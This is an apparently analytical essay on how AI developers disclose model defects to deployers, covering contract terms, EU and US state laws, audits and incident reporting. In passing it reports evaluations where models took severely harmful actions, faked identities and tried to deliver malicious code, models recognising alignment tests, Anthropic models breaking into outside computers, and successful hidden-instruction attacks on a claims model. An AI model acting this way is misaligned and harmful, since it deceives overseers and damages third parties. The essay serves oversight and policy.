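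Questioning a model takes few resources, so a deployer with no laboratory might well rely on it. Here the model answered correctly, but its answers gave no indication of what it would do. Five other models, including two from OpenAI, showed a similar gap between answers and behavior, although for some of them it depended on how the researchers worded the question.

The researchers also built 100 new scenarios and ran eight models through them. Four of the models appear in Anthropic's tests as well.

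| Model | Took a severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Anthropic's column covers several kinds of harmful act, including faking an identity, while AISI's covers only the last stage of one kind of attack. Mythos 5 did by far the worst on both tests. But someone labeling Opus 5 with a single failure rate could justify either 31 percent or 1 percent.

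It is also unclear whether the newer models are really better behaved. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of its runs, while Anthropic's later models raised it far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better training and how much from recognising the test.

A low rate may also mean that the attack was too difficult. Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but the reasons they gave for stopping were mostly practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. Opus 5 mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of bounds. A deployer who gives a model a working email address and access to its code removes some of those obstacles, and may see behaviour that did not appear in the test.

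### What the developer knows and the deployer does not

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats known and unknown misalignment separately, where misalignment is a tendency to act against the developer's intentions. It argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely. Its stated limitations include the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities, or recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

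Outside reviewers were only partly convinced by the argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed it on behalf of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, so their agreement is weak evidence about the next, more capable model. It also concerns catastrophes rather than the ordinary faults that would cost an insurer money.

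METR's reviewers saw Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public one. Those examples made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A deployer with only the public version would have been too confident in that monitoring. The reviewers' own view was also limited, because they worked from the report alone in what they describe as a relatively lightweight exercise. Anthropic could also veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions.

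Developers can have legitimate reasons for withholding evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, rather than defects in its products. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help competitors. A deployer cannot check such an explanation, though METR was at least able to disclose the redactions and how much its conclusions relied on the redacted evidence.

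The developer's advantage is smaller for common faults that anyone with access to the model can measure. OpenAI repeated its forecasts using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, instead of its private traffic. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, but the forecasts were still informative. An outsider would have much more trouble finding out which versions the developer rejected, what staff noticed in training, and what other customers have complained about.

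Deployers can still test a model on their own records, which the developer doesn't have. If an insurer tested a model on 30,000 old claims with known outcomes and found no serious errors, it could put the model's failure rate on similar claims below 1 in 10,000.

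## What AI buyers are promised and told today

An insurer that has tried a model on its own old claims still has to accept the developer's terms before using it. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover only businesses, the company supplies its models "as is" and does not warrant that their answers are accurate, complete or error-free. The customer must judge whether the answers suit its purpose and whether a person should check them, and must warn its users not to rely on factual statements without checking them.

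If the model fails anyway, the insurer can recover at most what it paid Anthropic in the previous 12 months. Suppose it pays $120,000 a year, and the model misreads handwritten dates and wrongly approves $900,000 of claims. The cap leaves the insurer with at least $780,000 of the loss. It may have to bear all of it, because the terms also exclude indirect losses, and Anthropic could argue that the mistaken payments are indirect. The limits apply even if Anthropic was negligent or could have foreseen the loss. But they apply only as far as the law permits, and California law, which governs most of these contracts outside Europe, does not let a company contract out of liability for its own fraud.

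OpenAI's services agreement offers slightly more. In the May 2025 version, OpenAI warrants that the service will match its documentation "in all material respects" and otherwise supplies it "as is". (Federal law bars sellers of consumer goods from combining a written warranty with an "as is" clause in this way, but the ban does not protect businesses.) How much the warranty covers depends on how specific the documentation is. If the documentation gives a maximum length for documents and the model rejects shorter ones, OpenAI has broken its promise. The insurer has a claim over misread dates only if the documentation described how well the model reads dates.

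OpenAI's current agreement took effect in January 2026. According to *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026), an entry in ConductAtlas' archive of such documents, the agreement limits what a customer can recover to 12 months' fees, as the older version did, and makes fees non-refundable by default. OpenAI also does not guarantee that it will correct defects, whereas a carmaker under a lemon law must repair a serious defect or take the car back.

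In the 2025 version, the cap did not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A customer who could show that OpenAI's staff knew of a dangerous fault and hid it might recover more than the cap, but she would need evidence from inside the company, just as a used-car buyer needs evidence from the seller.

If OpenAI updates its service in a way that materially reduces what it can do, it must notify the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to end the contract. An insurer could easily need longer to find out how an update affects its claims. The insurer may also get no notice if the new version is worse at Portuguese but better at most other things.

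A company that downloads an open-weight model, which it can run on its own computers, gets even less. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which covers the large Chinese model Kimi K2, excludes all warranties. Moonshot based it on a standard licence that also excludes all liability. Willison (2026) writes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot's only change was to require very large commercial users to display the model's name. An insurer that runs the model itself can at least decide when to change versions.

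### How unusual these terms are

Most of this is normal for software. Common Paper, which provides standard contracts, reports that 96 percent of agreements for online software cap liability at the amount of the fees. ConductAtlas' *No warranty that Services will meet Customer requirements* (2026) finds disclaimers like OpenAI's on 292 of 352 platforms, including Netflix. But a faulty AI model can do more harm than a film that stutters on Netflix, because an insurer may have let the model decide thousands of claims before anyone notices the fault.

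AI vendors differ from other software companies mainly in how rarely they promise that the product will work as described. Mack compares the two groups in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, using data from TermScout, a firm that rates contracts.

| Share of vendors' contracts that | AI | Online software generally |
|---|---|---|
| Cap the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Warrant that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
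| Commit the vendor to complying with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Mack does not give the number of AI contracts, so small differences between the columns may mean little. But the gap in the second row is large, and it concerns the promise that would help a deployer most. A large bank may negotiate better terms than these, but a small firm that clicks "I agree" cannot.

Vendors argue that they cannot give firm warranties on a product whose answers depend partly on chance. That is a good reason not to promise that every answer will be right, but a weaker one for refusing to promise an error rate, which the customer can check by counting mistakes. Mack suggests tying warranties to measured performance, with retraining or a credit on the bill when the model falls short. A developer could reasonably reply that the error rate depends on the customer's documents and instructions, so the two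 sides would first have to agree on a test.

Developers do accept one large risk. Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to defend business customers against claims that the service infringes someone's copyright or other intellectual property, and the usual cap on liability does not apply. They make this promise even though neither can check every answer its models will give against every protected work. In TermScout's sample, only a third of AI vendors offered this kind of promise, called an indemnity.

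The indemnities have conditions. Anthropic's does not cover answers that the customer has modified, or uses that the customer should have known were infringing. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), a study of the terms of AI coding tools, notes that OpenAI withdraws its protection for outputs if the customer disabled or ignored the relevant filters. These conditions limit moral hazard, since a fully protected customer would have little reason to leave the filters on. But the indemnities don't depend on whether the developer knew a particular answer was copied. Developers may be willing to offer them because rights holders would probably sue them anyway, and they can spread the cost over many customers.

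Other indemnities require the user to protect the vendor. The same study found that Replit, which offers an online coding tool, requires its users to cover any loss Replit suffers from their use of the platform. JetBrains, another maker of programming tools, requires users to cover claims about the tool's outputs as well as their own inputs.

Consumers are promised no more than business buyers. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and Birhane, 2026) examines the consumer terms of six generative AI services from the position of a customer in the EU. All six disclaimed assurances about quality, whether or not the customer paid. European consumer law may override some of that wording, but a customer who believes it may never complain.

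### Known and foreseeable faults in the EU

With so few promises in the contract, a deployer depends more on what the developer tells it beforehand. Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to give deployers instructions for use. These must include the level of accuracy to expect and "any known or foreseeable circumstance", including reasonably foreseeable misuse, in which using the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

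Because of the word "foreseeable", not knowing about a fault is a poor excuse. Suppose a supplier never tested its hiring tool on applicants with foreign qualifications, and the tool ranks them too low. The supplier did not know about the fault, but it could have foreseen that such people would apply and that a tool not tested on them might rank them wrongly.

The Act treats only certain uses as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. A motor insurer's system for sorting claims is probably not among them. The rules for high-risk uses were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

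Article 53 covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind most chatbots, and has applied since August 2025. It requires developers to give companies that build a model into their own systems "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. Annex XII lists the minimum information they must provide, including the model's intended tasks, its size, the formats it accepts, its licence and some information about its training data. The list does not include error rates or known defects. An insurer building a claims tool could argue that it can't understand a model's limitations without knowing its serious faults, but the developer could answer that it had supplied every item on the list.

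### Colorado drops a phrase

In 2024 Colorado passed a law with a standard much like Article 13's, but it never came into operation. It would have required developers of systems used for decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters to tell deployers about "known or reasonably foreseeable limitations". According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, developers would also have owed a general duty of reasonable care, and critics said the law would stifle innovation.

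The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, became law in May 2026 and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers to describe "known limitations", including "known risks" and circumstances in which deployers should not use the system. It drops the words "reasonably foreseeable" from this duty and also removes the separate duty of care.

The new law does not define "known", so a court could still read it to include what a developer should have known. But the law uses broader words elsewhere, requiring developers to notify deployers of any update that they "know or reasonably should know" is likely to have a material effect on the system's outputs or performance. The contrast suggests that a "known" limitation is one the developer is actually aware of. If so, a developer that never tested its hiring tool on applicants over 60 has no known limitation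 concerning them to disclose when it first supplies the tool. When it updates the tool, it has to consider the likely effects of the change.

Some deployers will get no documentation, because a developer owes it only if the developer sold, advertised or set up the system to influence such decisions. A chatbot's developer can stay outside the law altogether by not marketing the chatbot for such decisions and by forbidding that use in its usage policy. An employer who uses the chatbot to rank applicants anyway has no right to a list of its known limitations. Developers may also withhold trade secrets, but they must tell the deployer when they leave out information the deployer needs for its own notices to consumers.

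Only the state's attorney general can enforce this law, so a deployer that did not receive the required documentation cannot sue under it. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a developer 60 days to correct a violation if correction seems possible, unless the developer broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. A developer that left a limitation out of the documentation could correct the violation by sending the missing page, but this would not help an employer that had already rejected good applicants. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, but the legislature gave the state's law department only $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee.

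If a system's recommendation leads an employer to discriminate illegally, the law requires a court to divide the fault between developer and deployer. The law's one effect on contracts is to void any clause that shifts the cost of one side's own discrimination to the other. The law makes an exception for a developer whose customer used the system in a way the developer had not intended, if the developer supplied the required documentation. This exception gives developers a better reason to write the documentation than the threat of a fine does, because the office that issues fines has so few staff.

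The details were still unsettled in the autumn of 2026. The attorney general's office published interim draft rules on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. The office said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, Crenshaw (2026) objected that this statement would not bind the office later. He asked for the duties to start at least 12 months after the final rules. EPIC, a privacy group, joined consumer groups in asking for stronger rules. If the office keeps to its statement, a developer that carelessly omits a known limitation is unlikely to face enforcement at first.

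The AI company xAI added to the uncertainty by challenging the 2024 law in court in April 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that the case might delay the new law. Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reports that enforcement is suspended because of the lawsuit. However, on November 20, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still treated January 1 as the start date.

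### What hospitals hear from their suppliers

Colorado's law exempts most hospitals in the state, and companies that handle patient data for them, except when they make employment decisions. Since January 2025, however, a federal rule has required makers of certified health-record software to give hospitals up to 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply. These "source attributes" include the tool's known risks and limitations, and how well it performed in tests.

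For some attributes, such as results from testing on outside data, the software must show when the information is missing. A doctor can then tell a tool that did well in outside tests from one that nobody tested that way. Buyers could not make that distinction from a blank space on the 1981 car sticker. But the rule does not require anyone to run the missing test. In December 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing the requirement as part of a wider cut in regulation.

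A supplier that volunteers an error rate faces a different risk, because a regulator may challenge the figure. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals an AI tool that summarises patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is a statement the model has made up. The Texas attorney general alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals. They settled in September 2024, with no fine and no admission of wrongdoing.

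By the 3/*n* rule, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 summaries in a row without a severe error to support its claim at 95 percent confidence. Its checkers would also have had to be able to recognise every such error.

Under the settlement, Pieces must explain how it calculates any figures it advertises and tell customers about "known or reasonably knowable" harmful uses and misuses of its products. "Knowable" includes what a company could have learned from a test it chose not to run, so this is close to a duty to inspect. But the settlement binds only one company and lasts five years.

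Wording matters most when a cheap test would have revealed the fault. Suppose a system often misreads Portuguese documents, and its developer never tested it on any. The table assumes that each rule applies to the system.

| Rule | Words that fix the standard | Must the developer warn deployers? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | "known or foreseeable" | Probably, if Portuguese documents were likely and the errors could endanger people or their rights |
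| Colorado's 2024 law | "known or reasonably foreseeable" | Probably |
| Colorado's 2026 law | "known" | Probably not |
| US health-software rule | "known" | Probably not |
| Pieces settlement | "known or reasonably knowable" | Probably, if the errors made some use of the product harmful |

Even the broader standards leave room for argument. After someone had been harmed by a failure in a language the developer didn't test, a court would have to decide how many languages a reasonable developer should have tested.

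### What developers publish

Developers already publish a good deal about their models without being legally required to. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores large developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

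The researchers changed their questions between the two years and added companies that tend to disclose little, so the fall does not prove that any particular developer became more secretive. The differences between companies' scores in the same year are better evidence. IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can answer nearly all the questions. But many of the questions cover topics such as training data and computing power, and the answers would not help an insurer judge whether the model can read a claim form. A company can also score highly by disclosing a great deal about a poor model.

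Independent testers provide some of the missing information. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, measures how often each one guesses when it lacks the answer. Buyers could not learn this from the developers' terms, which disclaim accuracy in much the same words.

A deployer could still misread such a figure, because a low rate of guessing does not guarantee few wrong answers. Suppose one model answers 90 of an insurer's 100 questions correctly, gets six wrong and responds "I don't know" to four. Its guessing rate is six out of ten, or 60 percent. Another answers only 50 correctly, gets six wrong and responds "I don't know" to 44. Its rate is six out of 50, or 12 percent, though it gives just as many wrong answers. An insurer with staff to look up the missing answers might not mind the second model's gaps, but a company running an unattended helpline would probably prefer the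 first model, provided that its wrong answers were not dangerous.

### What people do with an accuracy score

The lemons-market experiment by Erlei and colleagues tested whether people can use a figure that is accurate but incomplete. Its 330 participants judged loan applications, pictures of skin lesions and hotel reviews. Good AI systems were right 90 percent of the time and poor ones 15 percent. Depending on the version of the market, three, six or nine of the ten systems on offer were poor.

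Some participants saw how each system had scored for accuracy. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the poor ones, which performed well in tests and badly in use because of faulty training data. A participant who avoided low scores could therefore still choose a poor system. With three poor systems in the market, eight had high scores and seven of those were good, so picking one of the eight at random gave her

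⅞ × 90 + ⅛ × 15 ≈ 81 percent

right answers. The table does the same sum for the other markets. The last column converts the measured gain in participants' earnings into right answers, each of which earned them 30 coins.

| Poor systems out of ten | Right if she picks any system | Right if she picks one with a high score | Extra right answers per ten decisions when participants saw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
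| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3, which could be chance |

The researchers expected people to get about 55 percent right on their own. By that estimate, with six poor systems, delegating was better than working alone only if participants saw the scores. With nine poor systems, a typical participant would have done better to ignore the systems, even with the scores.

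Participants who saw scores chose better systems than those who saw none, but they delegated about as often. The scores did little to help them decide whether to use a system at all. A deployer comparing models by their published results could make the same mistake and pick the best of several models when none is good enough for the job.

Another 30 people were shown all the information in a market with nine poor systems and one good one. They got about three more answers right in every ten than people who were shown none. But they delegated only about 58 percent of their 30 decisions, and so missed about five right answers. Erlei and colleagues suggest that they may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI, but the experiment does not show which.

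The poor systems in the experiment were unrealistically bad. A system that is right only 15 percent of the time on questions with two possible answers does worse than guessing, which is right half the time. Poor models in the real market are more likely to be right in most cases and wrong in a particular kind of case, which a single accuracy score would hide. The scores in the experiment were also always truthful, and the good systems stayed on sale no matter how little people used them.

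Unlike most deployers, the participants learned after every decision whether it had been right. Even with that feedback, those who saw no scores learned little over 30 rounds about how many of the systems were poor.

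## Compulsory testing and continuing disclosure

An insurer may know a model's overall accuracy but not whether anyone tested it on claims in Portuguese. A duty to disclose known defects does little to help, because a developer that never ran the test has nothing to disclose, and neither does one that ran it and found nothing wrong. The Federal Trade Commission came close to a solution in 1980 with its "No Rating" column for the parts of a car that a dealer had not inspected. The equivalent for AI would require developers to state what they tested, how they tested it, who ran the tests and what the results were, and to write "not tested" beside anything they had skipped on a standard list.

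### A one-page test statement

The example below is for an imaginary model, ClaimSorter 2, which decides whether an insurer can pay a claim without human review.

| What the model has to handle | Test | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed claims in English | 30,000 past claims from three insurers | Developer | 60 wrong decisions (1 in 500) |
| Handwritten dates | 5,000 scanned forms | Developer | 150 misread (3 in 100); have a person check these |
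| Claims above $100,000 | 3,000 past claims | Outside laboratory, paid by the developer | No wrong decisions; the true rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000 |
| Claims in Portuguese | Not tested | – | – |
| Instructions to the model hidden in a claim form | 400 attempts | Outside security firm, paid by the developer | 12 worked; wording withheld until a repair is ready |

| Other entries | |
|---|---|
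| Settings | The developer's recommended instructions, with forms scanned as PDF files |
| Versions tried | Four, of which this is the last |
| Suspected faults | Two customers report low values for water damage; the developer has not reproduced the fault |
| Signature | A company officer confirms that the form includes every test of these kinds on this version |

The form distinguishes most of the five things a blank could mean on the 1981 car sticker. A developer that did not look for a fault must write "not tested", whether or not the fault exists. A developer that looked and found nothing gives the number of tests, so the insurer can use the 3/*n* rule to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. Neither the insurer nor the developer can still tell a sound model from one whose fault did not appear in the tests.

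To hide a known fault, a developer now has to lie rather than just keep quiet, either by writing "not tested" when it did test or by making up a result. That lie should be easier to prove than a car dealer's silence, because model tests run on computers and leave records, which the law can require the developer to keep.

The entry for suspected faults is meant for a developer that suspects a defect but chooses not to investigate, like a dealer who hears a knock in a car and decides not to look. It is the weakest part of the form because a developer can avoid writing its suspicions down.

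Existing laws require much less. California's SB 53, a new state law on large AI models, requires developers to list the languages that a new model supports, but not to state whether they tested it in those languages. The text of the act is in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

### Would anyone read it?

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that compulsory disclosure rarely works, because people don't read what they receive, or can't use it. A single disclosure may be too long, and even short ones can become too numerous for anyone to attend to them all. The number of disclosures is the harder problem for AI, because a general-purpose model may have hundreds of uses, and an insurer may use a dozen models, each with a new version every few months.

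A separate page for each use would help, because the insurer could ignore the pages on drug doses and computer code. Illinois will require large developers to publish their summaries of certain risk assessments in a machine-readable format. If test statements were machine-readable too, an insurer could use software to find every model tested on at least 1,000 claims in Portuguese. Firms that compare models could run the same search for customers who never open the form.

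Nobody has tried such a form on real deployers. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, accuracy scores helped people choose between AI systems but hardly helped them decide whether to use one at all. An insurer might likewise see four rows of respectable results and ignore a fifth marked "not tested". Still, that label makes it harder to assume that the system is sound because no defect is reported.

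Developers may object that the form gives away trade secrets. It discloses the model's failure rates, which competitors will certainly quote, but almost nothing about how the developer trained it. The risk of helping attackers is more serious, so the row on hidden instructions gives the number of successful attacks but not their wording.

### A duty to test

If every developer writes "not tested" in every row, as commenters expected car dealers to do under the 1980 plan, deployers learn very little. A large insurer can refuse to buy a model until the developer runs the tests the insurer cares about, but a small one usually can't. A duty to test would set a minimum level of testing for everyone.

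Someone then has to choose the tests. A legislature could write them into a statute, but they would be out of date within a year or two. Developers know their models best, but they have an interest in choosing tests that their models pass. For a claims model, insurers may be the best choice, perhaps through a trade body, because they know which errors cost money and receive new claims every day.

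New claims also make it harder for developers to train their models to pass. If the 1,000 test claims are public, a model may do well on them because its training data included the answers. Testing it on claims that people filed after its training ended prevents this. The trade body could publish the kinds of claim it tests and the pass mark, and draw new claims each quarter.

Training a model for the test is sometimes useful. A developer that works on handwritten dates until its model passes has fixed a defect, provided that the test resembles the insurer's forms. The problem is a product that does well only in the test. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. A language model that recognises a test could mislead its testers in a similar way, even if nobody at the company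 planned it.

A developer can also get a poor model through the test by trying enough versions. Suppose the pass mark is at most 15 errors in 1,000 claims, and a model makes 20 on average. It has about a 15 percent chance of passing by luck. If the developer makes ten equally poor versions and tests each on new claims, the chance that at least one will pass is about 80 percent. The example form therefore has an entry for the number of versions tried.

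Cost is a stronger objection to a duty to test than to a duty to fill in the form, because a developer can write "not tested" for free. A $200,000 set of tests adds $200 per customer for a developer with 1,000 customers, but $20,000 per customer for a developer with ten. Exempting small developers would spare them this expense, but an insurer loses just as much when a small developer's model misreads a date as when a large developer's does. Sharing the test claims and the software that marks the answers would cut the cost without an exemption.

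Compulsory tests would make some discoverable defects known, but they would do little about faults that nobody has imagined. Before Anthropic's models broke into outside computers, no regulator would have thought to require a test with some signs that it was simulated and others that it was real. A regulator could now require such a test for the next model.

### What Illinois will audit

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Before that, a draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits starting in 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly analysis. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had pushed for audits in both California and New York,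 but neither state's final law included them.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires annual audits, beginning in 2028, of developers that have revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new model. The auditor checks whether they have done so.

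The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The risk must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. An insurer therefore won't learn anything about misread dates from the audit.

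The developer also writes the framework, including the thresholds for when a model is dangerous, so an auditor could find that a developer followed a weak framework perfectly. And the developer decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The act is therefore closer to a requirement that developers keep their own promises than to the compulsory inspection that the Commission's staff proposed for used cars.

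The act's best feature is the access it gives auditors. METR's reviewers worked from Anthropic's report alone, but a developer must give an Illinois auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on the premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish it with a summary. It may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret.

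The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But an auditor that earns $1 million a year from a developer will want the job again next year, and the act sets no limit on how long the two can work together. The state could remove the incentive to please the developer by assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund. It already has a way to raise the money, because the act charges large developers for the cost of administering the law.

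A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. Only the attorney general can sue.

### California's voluntary verifiers

By contrast, California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, is a voluntary framework that takes effect on January 1, according to the office of its author, Senator Jerry McNerney. The final wording, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require anyone to hire a verifier or undergo an audit, so Mills is wrong to call it a compliance requirement.

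The act gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven skill in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must review the criteria regularly and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This is a reasonable way to keep standards current, although the engineers will help write standards for their own employers' products. Unlike the Illinois audits, these assessments can cover risks other than catastrophes, so a verifier could assess a claims model.

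An audit gives a developer one legal benefit. If someone sues over harm from its model, the fact that an auditor followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a court can consider it and still find against the developer. This is probably better than full protection, which would make an easy audit very valuable to a careless developer.

A companion law signed the same day regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 anyone who sells or carries out audits of compliance with California's AI laws must first join a public register, and people can report registered auditors for misconduct. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply for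 a job with the company days later.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the register as premature. Citizen Portal quotes its witness as warning that, without objective standards for audits, a register would "breed distrust". The warning was fair, because an auditor can confirm that a developer ran the tests it promised but has no agreed standard for judging whether they were enough. The working groups under SB 813 may produce one. MLex (2026) expects the two laws to prepare the way for compulsory audits. Mills reports that on September 18 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend further measures, which will probably include outside evaluators.

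### Incidents after release

Testing before release will always miss some faults, but developers keep learning about their models afterwards. A fault that occurs once in ten million claims would affect an insurer with 250,000 claims a year about once in 40 years. A developer with 100 such customers could hear of it two or three times a year, if the customers noticed and reported it. A deployer that pays by the request makes a new purchase every day, so a developer that has known of a fault for a month can hardly argue that it learned of the fault after the sale.

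California, New York and Illinois all require developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. New York's governor signed the final version of its law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The table compares these laws with the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers digital products in general.

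| Law | What the company must report | Main deadline | Must it tell customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after deciding that one occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief | No |
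| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Security flaw that attackers are using, or severe security incident | 24 hours after becoming aware, for a first warning | Yes, if it affects them |

The phrase "reasonable belief" brings back the constructive knowledge standard that the Commission adopted for used cars in 1981. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer cannot delay its report by refusing to reach a conclusion, but it must still have learned the facts. A record of Anthropic's fourth break-in went unread from January to August, so Anthropic arguably had not learned the facts during that time, even though it had the evidence.

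Anthropic would probably not have had to report the break-ins under any of the three state laws. To count as a critical safety incident, an event must involve death or injury, harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The break-ins harmed strangers' computers, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. Newsom's order may change this, since Mills expects the recommendations to extend reporting to loss of control.

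The reports do little for deployers in any case. All three states exempt the reports from public-records laws and will release only anonymised totals, either to the public or to the governor and legislature. An insurer that uses the model involved in an incident might never hear about it. Keeping some details from attackers and competitors makes good sense, but it doesn't justify keeping customers ignorant of a fault they could work around.

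### Known vulnerabilities in Europe

The Cyber Resilience Act requires more than disclosure. From December 2027, companies may sell digital products in the EU only "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", in the words of Prighter's *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements*. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use, such as a lock that opens with a widely known default password. A product may still have vulnerabilities that nobody has found, as Sorena AI's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Known Exploitable Vulnerabilities at Launch* (2026) points out.

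On its own, such a ban would give makers a strong reason not to look for flaws, because finding one could delay a launch. The act reduces this danger by requiring makers to assess their products' security risks, keep the assessment up to date, and deal with vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years.

The ban would be hard to apply to language models. A programmer can usually repair a faulty lock before it goes on sale, but training a model to resist one phrase that gets round its safeguards does not guarantee that it will resist the next. If every such phrase known to work counted as an exploitable vulnerability, a developer might have to keep its model off the market indefinitely. Telling deployers about the weakness would be more realistic.

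The duty to report began on September 11, 2026, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the duty depends on what a company knows, so the company need not search its old products for flaws. But a customer's complaint or a news story can start the reporting period. The European Commission's guidance treats a company as aware once an initial assessment has made it reasonably certain, so a company may benefit from starting that assessment late. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

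The most useful provision for deployers, in Article 14 (available on EUR-Lex), requires the maker to tell affected users, and sometimes all users, about the flaw and how to protect themselves. If the maker takes too long, the national security team that received its report may tell them instead. A similar notice for an AI model could name the version, describe the requests that go wrong, estimate how often they fail, and suggest a workaround.

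The act also includes safeguards against helping attackers. Authorities can delay passing a report to their counterparts in other countries, and a flaw goes into the public European database only after a repair or some other protection is available. Reporting a flaw does not by itself increase a company's liability, so the company has less reason to hide it. The national teams can help small firms with their reports.

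However, the act does not cover most AI models. It excludes software that runs remotely and that customers access over the internet, unless the software supports another product, such as a connected toy. It also covers only security defects, so it does not address a model that undervalues Portuguese claims when no attacker is involved.

### Reports from outsiders

Outside researchers have looked for security flaws in software for decades. They usually tell the company first and publish later, which gives it time to fix the flaw. Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed extending this practice to all kinds of AI flaws, with standard report forms, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a way to send one report to every company it concerns.

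The same trick often works on several companies' models, so a report about one model may matter to other developers too. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) discusses a coordination centre that would label each report and forward it to subscribers. Meta could subscribe to reports about its model Llama 3.3, for example, and a government agency to reports about cybersecurity. An insurer could subscribe to reports about the model it uses and learn of a fault even if the developer did not disclose it.

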